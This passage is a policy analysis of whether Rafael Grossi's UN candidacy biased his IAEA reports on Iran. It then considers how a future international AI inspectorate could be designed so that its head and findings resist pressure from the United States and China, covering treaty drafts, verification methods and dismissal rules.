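| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

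Grossi was two votes short of the nine he needed. Three permanent members opposed him, one more than in October. The ballots do not show which three, but Russia and China can account for only two, so at least one must have been the United States, Britain or France, which had all sponsored the resolution of June 2025.

María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador withdrew the next day, leaving seven candidates (Farge and Brunnstrom, 2026, *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, had already called on candidates without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*). By 4 December most diplomats were focusing on Grynspan and Nusseibeh. António Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and Waltz said the Council might need "contingency plans". Some diplomats expected a caretaker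 to run the UN while the search continued, probably with new candidates.

Some of Iran's sympathisers see Grossi's candidacy as a weakness to exploit. In November Safarov told Sputnik's Persian service that Iran could deny him the UN post and even end his political career. Iran has no vote in the Council, so it would have to persuade governments that do.

### Has ambition bent his reports?

A candidate who needs the support of all five permanent members of the Security Council cannot win by pleasing only the United States. The five were split on Iran. Three sponsored the resolution of June 2025, while Russia and China voted against it. An ambitious head should therefore be more tempted to be vague than to take sides. Such a head would probably write conclusions that each side can interpret as it likes, and avoid saying which states carried out the bombing.

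Some of Grossi's public statements fit this prediction. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, he told reporters in June 2026 that a Secretary-General is not a secular pope or a judge, and should solve problems instead of accusing people. The head of an inspectorate, however, sometimes has to accuse. On 2 March, two days into the war, he opened a special session of the Board by mentioning "the military attacks" without naming an attacker (IAEA, 2026). Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026) reports that the mission accused him of a double standard. But the IAEA has no mandate to judge wars, and a head without further ambitions might have chosen the same words.

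His findings are a better test, and they did not become vague. In September, during the race, he warned the Board about proliferation. In October he told the Security Council, whose members were about to vote on him again, that giving inspectors access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Russia is unlikely to have welcomed this. The simplest explanation for his harsher language is that his inspectors had not seen the uranium for more than a year. A sceptic could say that he was courting the three Western powers, but at least one of them opposed him in November anyway.

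A draft showing that he had changed a technical conclusion against his staff's advice would be better evidence of distortion, as would a record of a government tying its vote to a report. No such document has come to light, though one might later, as the cable about Yukiya Amano's private assurances did. Outsiders can also compare how he treated similar facts before and during the campaign. The May 2025 report is a useful baseline because he signed it 14 months before the first poll, although he may already have had the UN post in mind. On the central question of whether Iran had an active weapons programme, he later claimed no more against Iran than the agency had in that report.

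In June 2025, Grossi answered the charge of bias by saying that the agency "has had a very honest assessment of the situation" (TASS's *IAEA experts saw no signs of creating nuclear weapons by Iran*). Any agency head would say this. His stronger defence is that the Board published the report along with its resolution, so anyone can check his statements against it. On this evidence, the claim that ambition distorted his reports is unproven, but his candidacy gave both camps a reason to suspect him.

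### Rules that bar or delay later office

Several legal systems limit what officials who scrutinise governments may do after leaving office. India's constitution bars a former Comptroller and Auditor General from any further office under the national or a state government. In the Philippines, the Ombudsman, who investigates officials, may not run in the first election after leaving the post. In 1946 the UN General Assembly asked member states not to offer a retiring Secretary-General a government post, at least immediately, if his confidential knowledge might embarrass other members. The letter that opened the current race for Secretary-General in November 2025 asked candidates who held UN posts to consider suspending their work during the campaign, but Grossi was still running the IAEA a year later.

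| Type of rule | Effect on an IAEA head who wants the UN post | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent bar | Can never run | Puts off able people early in their careers |
| Fixed delay | Must leave the IAEA well before running | May cost the head a contest that usually comes once in ten years |
| Leave during the campaign | Signs no reports while a candidate | Does not cover reports signed before the campaign |

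Suspending work during a candidacy is the mildest remedy, but it is also the least effective because an ambitious head can start pleasing governments years before declaring. It would also have put a deputy in charge of the agency during a war, and powerful states bargain over deputies' posts too. A permanent bar on taking the UN post would remove the temptation, but it seems excessive for someone who might leave the IAEA at 50.

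A delay of two or three years is the best compromise. Governments would find it harder to reward a report so long afterwards, and by then the head's successor would be signing the reports they cared about. The IAEA could write the delay into the head's contract, but it would need the General Assembly's help to enforce it, since the Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. Under a two-year rule, Grossi could have become Secretary-General in January 2027 only if he had left the IAEA by the end of 2024, five months before the report on Iran.

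## What the United States and China could hold over an AI inspectorate

No international inspectorate checks how governments and companies develop the most advanced AI systems. Researchers have drafted rules for one and studied how its inspectors could work, but the United States rejects any global control of AI. Rafael Grossi, whose International Atomic Energy Agency is the obvious model for an inspectorate, told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he also opposed global control. His candidacy for UN Secretary-General gave him a reason to agree with the United States, though he may have had others.

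### A draft treaty run by two governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, fears that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would wipe out humanity. Its governance team drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval above 10²². Training two existing models, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times the upper limit. The team concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

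A Director-General would run the inspectorate, called the Coalition Technical Body. An Executive Council would supervise it, and at first the Council's only members would be the United States and China. Other countries could join the treaty, and the Council could admit more members, but there would be no conference of all treaty members to vote on the Director-General.

| | Draft AI treaty | OPCW |
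|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first | 41 states |
| Head's term | Four years, renewable once | Four years, renewable once |
| Who can block a second term | Either power | Fourteen of the 41, if it comes to a vote |
| Who can remove the head early | Both powers together, with no grounds stated | No rule in the treaty, but the Conference did it in 2002 |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspect site | Both powers must agree | One member can request it |
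| Who pays | The Council's members | All members |

Scher and colleagues liken this Council to the IAEA's Board, which supervises nuclear safeguards. But the Board has 35 members and no vetoes, so the Security Council's control over UNMOVIC is a closer match.

The draft protects the head from dismissal by one power alone, because the Council decides by consensus. The United States removed José Bustani although China and Russia voted against it, but under the draft it would need China's agreement. Either power could still refuse the head a second term, whereas the United States would have needed 11 other states to do that to Mohamed ElBaradei. Either could also block the budget or veto the technical body's decisions. The article on the Director-General neither forbids the head to take instructions from governments nor provides for a hearing before a recall. The draft gives whistleblowers much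 more protection, covering dismissal, prosecution and the loss of a visa.

In an emergency, the Director-General could also immediately change the limits on training, chip clusters and research for 30 days, a power that the heads of the OPCW and the IAEA lack. The change would then lapse unless both the United States and China approved it. Because the Director-General could halt an expensive project for a month, the two countries would have a reason to seek control over the Director-General even when no finding is at stake.

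### Findings under two vetoes

Large training runs would need written approval from inspectors who represent the US and Chinese governments, and either side could withhold it. Dag Hammarskjöld thought that in 1919 the international civil service had stopped having officials represent their governments.

Short-notice inspections need consensus, so the United States and China could each block one at their own sites. The Council also decides whether a member has violated the treaty, so neither country could be found in violation without its own consent. The articles on inspections and disputes do not require an accused member to recuse itself.

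The less often an innocent power would veto inspections, the more suspicious a veto would look. Suppose again that there is a 10 per cent chance of a violation, and that a guilty power always vetoes the inspection. If an innocent power would veto half of all inspections to protect its secrets, a veto raises the estimated chance of a violation only to 18 per cent. If it would veto one in ten, the estimate rises to 53 per cent. Data centres hold military and commercial secrets, so 18 per cent seems more realistic.

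The draft gives its Director-General more freedom to publish, in one respect, than the OPCW's head has. The Director-General may release details of tests on AI models to the public if this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. The United States or China could presumably veto the release if it learned of the plan in time. The articles on inspections do not say whether other members or the public would see inspection results.

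These rules make more sense if neither power will ever trust the head. Under the draft, each would run its own verification with its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned, unfiltered. A captured head could therefore hide little from Washington or Beijing. As a last resort, a state could take military action on its own "credible evidence", and the Council would review the action. The other members would depend on the head's word far more than the two powers, and they would have no say in choosing the head.

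The drawback of the rule on sharing is that an American company that let inspectors in would have to assume that China would learn what they saw, and a Chinese company would have the same worry about the United States. To limit this, the draft bars inspectors from removing data and keeps models from countries that did not train them. It also requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to withhold nothing.

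### Research on methods of verification

Other recent work focuses on how to check compliance with an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It starts from the problem that no state will hold back its own AI if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

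Many of the best technical tools for verifying AI agreements do not work yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. Relying on access would make an early inspectorate especially dependent on the goodwill of the states it inspects, because a government can refuse inspectors entry more easily than it can defeat a mature monitoring device.

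*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes three kinds of verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also discusses how the two countries could develop the tools together. If a rival government could check a proof for itself, it would have less need to trust the inspectorate's head. But somebody would still have to decide which claims to check and what to report when a check failed.

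### Who has the chips and the specialists

Most of what an inspectorate would need to see is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone there. About 10 per cent has gone to China, including chips made in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also found that the leading AI laboratories use only part of this capacity, so inspecting the laboratories alone would not be enough.

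China is weaker in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. It also judges China to be 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock.

China's first declaration to an inspectorate would be awkward because of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's computing power. China would have to either document breaches of American export controls or break the treaty by making a false declaration. In either case, the head would have to report on the declaration to a Council that included the United States.

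Both powers also depend on Taiwan because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI (2026). Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites. But Beijing would help choose and supervise the head of an AI inspectorate, so Taiwan would have reason to see inspections as a way for China to learn about Taiwan's most valuable factories.

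Few people understand frontier AI. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They count 2,708 named contributors to six leading models, with 2,164 on the three American models and 544 on the three Chinese ones. These counts are of company staff and don't show nationality, but they suggest where an inspectorate would have to recruit. Its experts would often have worked for the companies they inspected and might hope to go back.

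### Means of pressure

The United States could deny inspectors visas, delay their entry to data centres or stop funding the inspectorate. It could also sanction the head, as it has sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court. An inspectorate that tested AI models would need a lot of computing power, and if it rented that from an American company, sanctions could cut off its access.

Washington can also press the governments whose votes a head might need on a larger council. In November 2026 it moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A country that wants American chips would hesitate to vote for a head Washington opposed.

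China could refuse inspectors access to its own sites, and it could put pressure on other countries by restricting exports. Wu (2026) recalls in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that in 2025 China answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries. No AI inspectorate exists, so neither power has used these tools against one, but both have shown that they will use them in other disputes.

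Intelligence would also give each country leverage over the inspectorate's head. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the technical body would rely mainly on what states found out, along with whistleblowers and its own monitoring, and would have no spy service. The best leads about a secret data centre in either country would probably come from the other. Either country could complain, as Iran did in 2025, that a finding against it came from an enemy's intelligence, and either could withhold leads from the head.

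### The positions of Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Other outlets quoted him as saying "robust" instead of "globalist", which would make the remark an objection to strict rules of any kind.

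Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety at the same meeting (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking that position while the United States refuses, and the position falls far short of a promise to open Chinese data centres. Under UN oversight, China could also veto anything that went through the Security Council.

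At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text, which both governments published in nearly the same form, although the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. So Washington objects to global bodies rather than to any agreement with Beijing, which makes a two-power council like the one in the draft treaty slightly less far-fetched than a large agency.

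The United States and China held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If an inspectorate grew out of these talks, either country could offer to accept a candidate to lead it, or to drop a complaint about one of its reports, in return for lower tariffs.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

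The closest existing body to an AI inspectorate is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members will publish an annual assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities and risks, but they do not inspect anything.

More than 2,600 people were candidates. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO. Guterres then recommended 40 names, and the Assembly voted on them as a single list on 12 February 2026. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

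The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments and lost it 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading Russian state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. China asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

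A single list makes it hard for a government to block one expert it dislikes, because it has to oppose the other 39 as well. The drawback is that a doubtful nominee gets in with the rest, as Ukraine's abstention shows. Neither effect would apply when choosing one Director-General.

The vote shows that the United States cannot stop the UN from creating an AI body that needs nothing from Washington. The panel can read published research without American permission, but an inspectorate that Washington had voted against would not get into the data centres that hold most of the world's AI chips.

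### Accuser and accused at once

In the disputes over Iraq, Syria and Iran, the great powers accused or protected the inspected state but were not inspected themselves. An AI inspectorate's findings would mainly concern the United States and China, its two strongest members, because they would have most of the sites.

In the earlier example, people who suspected that the accuser controlled the head could still believe an all-clear. When two powers accuse each other, people may suspect that either one controls the head, so they may doubt an all-clear too. The table uses the earlier figures for an honest inspectorate and the assumption that a captured head always clears the state that controls it and always accuses that state's rival.

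| Chance that each power controls the head | Chance of a violation after a report of "violation" | Chance of a violation after a report of "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 47% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 37% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 21% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |

Both kinds of report lose value, and in the last row they are worthless. Over several cases, though, outsiders could compare how the head treated the two powers, which would make a captured head easier to spot than if the head reported on only one country.

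Evidence about AI would also be easier to destroy than nuclear evidence. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles in Iran from a programme that had ended about two decades before, but a company could delete the records of a training run in an afternoon. A power that kept inspectors out for a few days might therefore make a case impossible to prove. American and Chinese experts cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say that an AI system that interfered with nuclear command networks could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The OPCW's team needed years to attribute the attacks in Syria. No inspectorate head could make a careful finding in minutes, so governments would act first and then press the inspectorate to agree with them.

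The two powers have one reason to show some restraint. If the United States destroyed a head's reputation to escape a finding, it could not use that head's word against China the following year, and the same holds for China. Russia had no such worry over Syria, because it was defending an ally, not relying on the investigators to check a rival. But this reason holds only if both powers expect to need the inspectorate about equally. The United States has about seven times as much computing power on its territory as China does, so it might expect inspections of its own sites to far outnumber the inspections of China that benefit it.

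## Rules that could protect an AI inspectorate's head and findings

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would put an AI inspectorate under the joint control of the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps that arrangement. The rules below are instead for an inspectorate with a conference of all its members, like the OPCW's. They could not force either power to open a data centre, but would make it harder to punish the inspectorate's head for a finding.

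### Tenure, removal and succession

The head should serve a single term of about seven years. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), Italy's delegate opposed renewable terms for judges because the wish for another term "might influence his decisions" (United Nations). Under the *Rome Statute*, the court's treaty, its prosecutor serves one term of nine years. The American campaign against Mohamed ElBaradei's third term shows why inspectorate heads need the same rule. Even with a single term, a powerful member state could still hold up the appointment of a strong candidate or promise the head a good job afterwards. The drawback is that the members would have to keep an honest but mediocre head for years.

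Barring the head from certain jobs for two or three years after leaving office would make such promises less valuable. Rafael Grossi hoped to become UN Secretary-General, but the head of an AI inspectorate might be more tempted by AI companies, which can pay far more than any international organisation. The ban should therefore cover working for, advising or owning shares in AI developers and chip makers, as well as taking posts that either government controls. A company could still hint that a job would be waiting when the ban ended. A longer ban would weaken that offer but put off more candidates, and the inspectorate would have to pay the former head in the meantime.

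The members should be able to dismiss the head only after an independent panel has found grave misconduct. The ILO Administrative Tribunal set roughly that condition in José Bustani's case, but it did not say what should happen if the members disagreed with the panel. The ICC's members faced that question in 2026. UN investigators had found evidence of nonconsensual sexual contact between the prosecutor, Karim Khan, and an aide, which he denies. Three judges chosen by the members reviewed the investigation and concluded that its findings "do not establish misconduct or breach of duty", partly because the investigators had not said which witnesses they believed (Associated Press' *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work*). The judges' advice did not bind the members, who removed Khan on 24 July by 82 votes to 13, with 15 abstentions (Just Security's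 *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor*).

Before the vote, Einarsen (2026) objected in *The Institutional Process against the Prosecutor* that diplomats were replacing the experts' view of the evidence with their own. He pointed out that they could not have done this to a judge, whose removal requires a recommendation from two-thirds of the other judges. Another article in Just Security argued that the Rome Statute gives the decision to the member states, and that flaws in the procedure should not settle it. That is a fair reading of the Statute, but the procedure left the central facts in dispute. The United States had also imposed sanctions on Khan and was campaigning to dismantle the court. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a government voted against Khan because it believed the allegations or because it wanted relief from American pressure.

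An AI inspectorate could avoid much of this with a standing panel, appointed before any dispute, that hears witnesses itself. Member states should be able to vote on dismissal only if the panel finds misconduct. The treaty should also fix the standard of proof in advance, because the ICC's member states had to keep writing new rules during Khan's case. The United States or China could still lobby over seats on the panel, or search for damaging material as American officials did when they listened to ElBaradei's calls. A guilty head might also keep the job. The ICC's judges required proof beyond reasonable doubt, and some of Khan's staff feared retaliation if he returned. A lower standard of proof, and suspension on full pay during the inquiry, would reduce these risks.

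Dismissal should also require the votes of two-thirds of all members, so that abstentions no longer help the state that wants the head gone. The votes of a third of the OPCW's members were enough to dismiss Bustani. Article 46 of the ICC's *Rome Statute* requires an absolute majority of all members to remove the prosecutor and two-thirds to remove a judge. Khan's opponents had 82 votes, far more than the 63 they needed but two short of the 84 needed against a judge. A power that could not find the votes might instead press the head to resign, as the United States pressed Bustani. The high threshold would also protect a head who was in fact working for one of the powers, since that power would need only a third of the members to abstain, stay away or vote no.

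If the head leaves early, a deputy should take over automatically. The resolution that created UNMOVIC did not provide for this. At the ICC, two deputies continued to lead the prosecutor's office after Khan's removal (So, 2026, *International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor pushed out over misconduct claims*). The ICC's prosecutor proposes three candidates for each deputy post and the members choose among them, which makes it harder for a great power to treat a post as its own. At an AI inspectorate, the deputy should come from neither power and should not be eligible to become the next head. Otherwise the deputy would have a reason to help remove the head and, once in charge, to please whoever votes on the next one. However, good candidates might refuse a job with no chance of promotion, and a power could also target the deputy. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the ICC, notes that American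 and Russian sanctions have reached both deputy prosecutors. Naming a second and third in line would help a little.

Finally, the head's contract should name a court, as UNESCO's did in 1999. The OPCW told the ILO Administrative Tribunal that Bustani could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration, but he could not have forced the organisation into any of them. The treaty should also let the court review a dismissal by the full conference, which would remove the doubt that *Casenote* raised about the Bustani judgment. The court should be able to suspend the dismissal for up to 60 days while it decides, with the deputy in charge. It could then reinstate the head without displacing a successor. This would create up to two months of uncertainty and might return a head whom most members distrust. The court could not lift American or Chinese sanctions or make either country pay its dues.

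### One head, two heads or a board

The United States and China might each want their own person to head the inspectorate. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three officials, representing the Western, Soviet and neutral states. A similar arrangement for an AI inspectorate would have an American and a Chinese head who both had to sign every finding. Another possibility is a board of one American, one Chinese and three members from other countries that decides by majority.

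The three can be compared using the earlier figures for an honest inspectorate. Suppose that a neutral head, or each neutral board member, has a 10 per cent chance of working for the United States and the same chance of working for China. Suppose also that each of the two joint heads has a 50 per cent chance of obeying their own government, and that the American and Chinese board members always obey theirs.

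| | Share of real violations reported | Chance of a violation after a report of one | Chance of a violation if there is no such report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral head | 74% | 37% | 3.3% |
| American and Chinese heads who must agree | 40% | 64% | 6.4% |
| Board of five, by majority | 78% | 54% | 2.5% |

A finding signed by both joint heads is very persuasive because the accused power's own national has accepted it. But half the violations that an honest inspectorate would report never become findings, and if each head always obeyed their own government, there would be no findings against either power.

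The board does better than the single head because a power needs two of the three neutral members to get a false result. This assumes a power has to win them over one at a time, but a threat to close the organisation would put pressure on all three at once. If they always gave in together, the board would do no better than one neutral head. A board is also slower, and it gives the powers five appointments to bargain over instead of one.

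The best arrangement probably combines a neutral head with a board. The head would run the staff, order inspections and write reports, and the board would vote only on whether the evidence shows a violation. If the board rejected the head's conclusion, it would have to publish its reasons beside the head's text. A powerful state would then have to influence both the head and the board to suppress a finding completely.

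### From mandate to published finding

Unlike the JIM's mandate, the inspectorate's should have no expiry date, and ending it should require a vote of two-thirds of all members. Without a renewal vote to block, a powerful state would probably try to block the budget, as opponents of the OPCW's power to name perpetrators did in 2018. The previous year's budget should therefore continue until the members agree on a new one. A large contributor could still withhold its own dues, so the inspectorate would also need a reserve worth about a year's spending. Some governments would hesitate to create a body they could not easily close. AI also changes quickly, so the treaty's technical limits would soon be out of date, but the members could review them every two years without putting the mandate to a vote.

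The head should have to publish by a fixed date. When the OPCW helps a member at its request, that member decides who sees the report, as Ukraine did in 2025. The rule for short-notice "challenge" inspections, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, is much better. The Director-General must promptly send every member the final report, with an assessment of the access and cooperation inspectors received. An AI treaty could replace "promptly" with 60 days from the inspectors' first request for access. A powerful state could not then delay the report by keeping inspectors out, because the report would record the refusal. If the state handed over crucial records only on day 59, the head could publish what was known and promise a supplement, but the state would probably present the incomplete report as an acquittal.

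Rejecting a finding should be very difficult. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only within 12 hours, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Three-quarters of all its members must vote to stop the inspection, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sat on the Council, that would require 31 of the other 39 members.

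The same rule could apply to findings as well as inspections. A finding would stand unless three-quarters of all members, without the votes of the two states concerned, rejected it for stated technical reasons. A powerful state could get around this by leaving the finding in place and persuading other governments to ignore it. It could also discourage states from asking for inspections. In the early years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it without asking for a challenge inspection. The rule's drawback is that a mistaken finding would be as hard to reject as a correct one, so the secretariat would need a duty to correct its own errors.

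Several laboratories should examine the evidence separately. The OPCW sends samples to a network of laboratories that must regularly pass proficiency tests to remain members (WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025)). Using more than one laboratory helped in Ukraine, where readers could see which results both laboratories had found. An AI inspectorate would mostly send out electricity records, chip logs, code and saved copies of models. Unlike a soil sample, a file can be sent in full to every laboratory. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, can prove that they all received the same one.

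The inspectorate could use three laboratories, one in the United States, one in China and one elsewhere, each publishing its own result. The American or Chinese government could order its laboratory to dispute any result it disliked. To make this harder, the inspectorate could mix real evidence with test files whose answers it already knew, without telling the laboratories which were which. But a laboratory might recognise real evidence from a famous case. Using three laboratories would also require three teams of scarce specialists and give thieves three places to steal a company's secrets.

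Inspectors who disagree with a report should be able to attach a short technical annex, and the inspectors who wrote the report should have to answer it. The OPCW did not allow such an annex in its Douma investigation. Each annex should have to identify the measurement or calculation it disputes, because a powerful state could plant an inspector to object to every finding against it. Even with this rule, the accused state could still quote an honest objection.

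### Measurements that both powers can repeat

A finding about AI depends less on anyone's word if the United States and China can each repeat the calculation behind it. Suppose inspectors find an undeclared site with 1,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Chips do not run at full speed throughout a training run, but if these averaged 40 per cent of it, the site performed 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. It would have passed the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Electricity records could show how long the chips had been working.

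The accused power might reply that the chips had averaged only 20 per cent, so the site would have needed 58 days. The dispute would then be about one number, which the chips' logs or a test on the same equipment could help to settle. The method also works for small sites. According to MIRI, the draft treaty covers any cluster equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about the same speed per chip, such a cluster would reach the treaty's lower limit of 10²² operations in 18 days, but would need almost five years to reach the upper limit.

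*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests combining such measurements with an international body. Devices on the chips would certify that a user was following the rules, and an organisation modelled on the IAEA would agree on standards and audit disputed cases. Governments might accept these checks more easily because they would take place locally and protect private information. But a power could tamper with the devices, use older chips without them or spread a training run over many small sites. Each government would also have to trust hardware that the other government or its companies might have designed.

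### What AI secrets would keep out of a report

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but requires it to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The Convention's annex on confidential information has the same legal force as the main text (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*). An AI treaty would need a similar annex, but secrets would be harder to separate from evidence. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could show what a company had built, but anyone who copied them would have the model.

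| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Whether the run was declared, its dates, a range for its size, and any refusal of access | Everyone |
| The full calculation and each laboratory's reasoning | All member states |
| Chip logs, code, training data and model weights | The laboratories, on computers with no outside connection |
| Test results that explain how to build a weapon or break into a system | A few named specialists |
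| The identity of whistleblowers and intelligence sources | The head and one reviewer |

Even the size of a training run can be a secret. A rival that knew how many operations a company had used, and how well the resulting model performed, could estimate how efficient the company's methods were. Instead of the exact number, the public report could give a range, such as 2 to 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would be enough to show that the run was over the limit.

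The accused state should be able to request cuts to the report but not make them. A reviewer from outside the head's office could decide disputed cases, and the report should mark each cut and give the reason. The public could check the arithmetic but not the logs, and would have to trust the laboratories for those.

### A vote to dismiss the head

Suppose an inspectorate with 60 member states, including the United States and China, finds an undeclared training run in one of those two countries. The accused country calls for the head's dismissal and threatens to stop paying its dues. Twenty-two members vote for dismissal, eight vote against and 30 abstain.

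| Rule | Votes needed | Result | States the accused power must still win over | States the head's supporters must win over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 20 of 30 | Dismissed | None | 4 abstainers, who must vote no |
| Two-thirds of all members | 40 of 60 | Stays in office | 18 | None |

Under the first rule, the power wins with 22 votes, or 37 per cent of the membership, when 16 would have been enough against the eight opposed. To save the head, supporters would have to persuade four abstaining governments to oppose a great power openly. Three would not be enough, because 22 to 11 is exactly a two-thirds majority.

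Under the second rule, the accused power has to persuade 18 of the 30 abstainers to vote yes, assuming the eight opponents still vote no. A government that wants to stay out of the quarrel can abstain without helping to remove the head. Barring the accused power and its rival from voting would hardly change either result. If the two had voted on opposite sides, the count without them would be 21 to 7, which is still more than two-thirds of the votes cast and still 18 short of the 39 needed from the other 58 members.

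The power might find those 18 votes if its threat were frightening enough, as the American funding threat was for the European Union in 2002. A secret ballot, which the ICC uses, would help because the power could not check whether a frightened government had voted as promised. Deferring the vote for a month would also help, because it would give other members time to find replacement funding. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the chairman to defer a contested vote for only 24 hours. If an independent panel had to find misconduct before a vote could take place, an unwelcome finding by the inspectorate would not be enough to trigger one.

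The higher threshold becomes a problem if the panel finds that the head has been working for one of the powers. That power could keep the head in office if 21 of the 60 members opposed removal or stayed away. If ten members could not vote because of unpaid dues, it would need only 11 others. Members without voting rights should therefore not count towards the total.

### Proposals from the literature and inferences from the cases

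Writers on AI governance have focused much more on detecting violations than on protecting the person who reports them. Most of the rules above therefore come from existing treaties and court decisions, or are inferences from the disputes over chemical and nuclear inspections.

| Rule | Already in a treaty, judgment or publication | Inference from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Single long term | *Rome Statute*, for the ICC's prosecutor | Its use for an inspectorate head |
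| Delay before later office | National rules for some auditors and investigators | Covering AI companies |
| Removal only for grave misconduct, after an independent hearing | ILO Administrative Tribunal | A panel whose finding is a condition for any vote |
| Two-thirds of all members | *Rome Statute*, for ICC judges | Its use for an inspectorate head |
| Automatic deputy | | The whole rule |
| Named tribunal | UNESCO's contract with its head | Power to suspend a dismissal |
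| Neutral head with a board of five | | The whole rule |
| Mandate without expiry, with a continuing budget | | The whole rule |
| Report to all members by a fixed date | Chemical Weapons Convention, without a fixed date | The 60-day limit |
| Three-quarters majority | Chemical Weapons Convention, for stopping an inspection | Its use for rejecting a finding |
| Several laboratories | OPCW practice | Hidden test files |
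| Recorded dissent | Separate opinions of international judges | Technical annexes by inspectors |
| Repeatable measurements | *The Open-Weight Paradox*, for checks on chips | The calculation from chips and electricity |

### Would the United States and China accept these rules?

The most serious objection is that the two powers would never join a body they could not influence, or would leave it after the first finding against them. Every rule that protects the head would then make the inspectorate less likely to exist. A weak inspectorate that both powers belonged to might do more good than a strong one without them.

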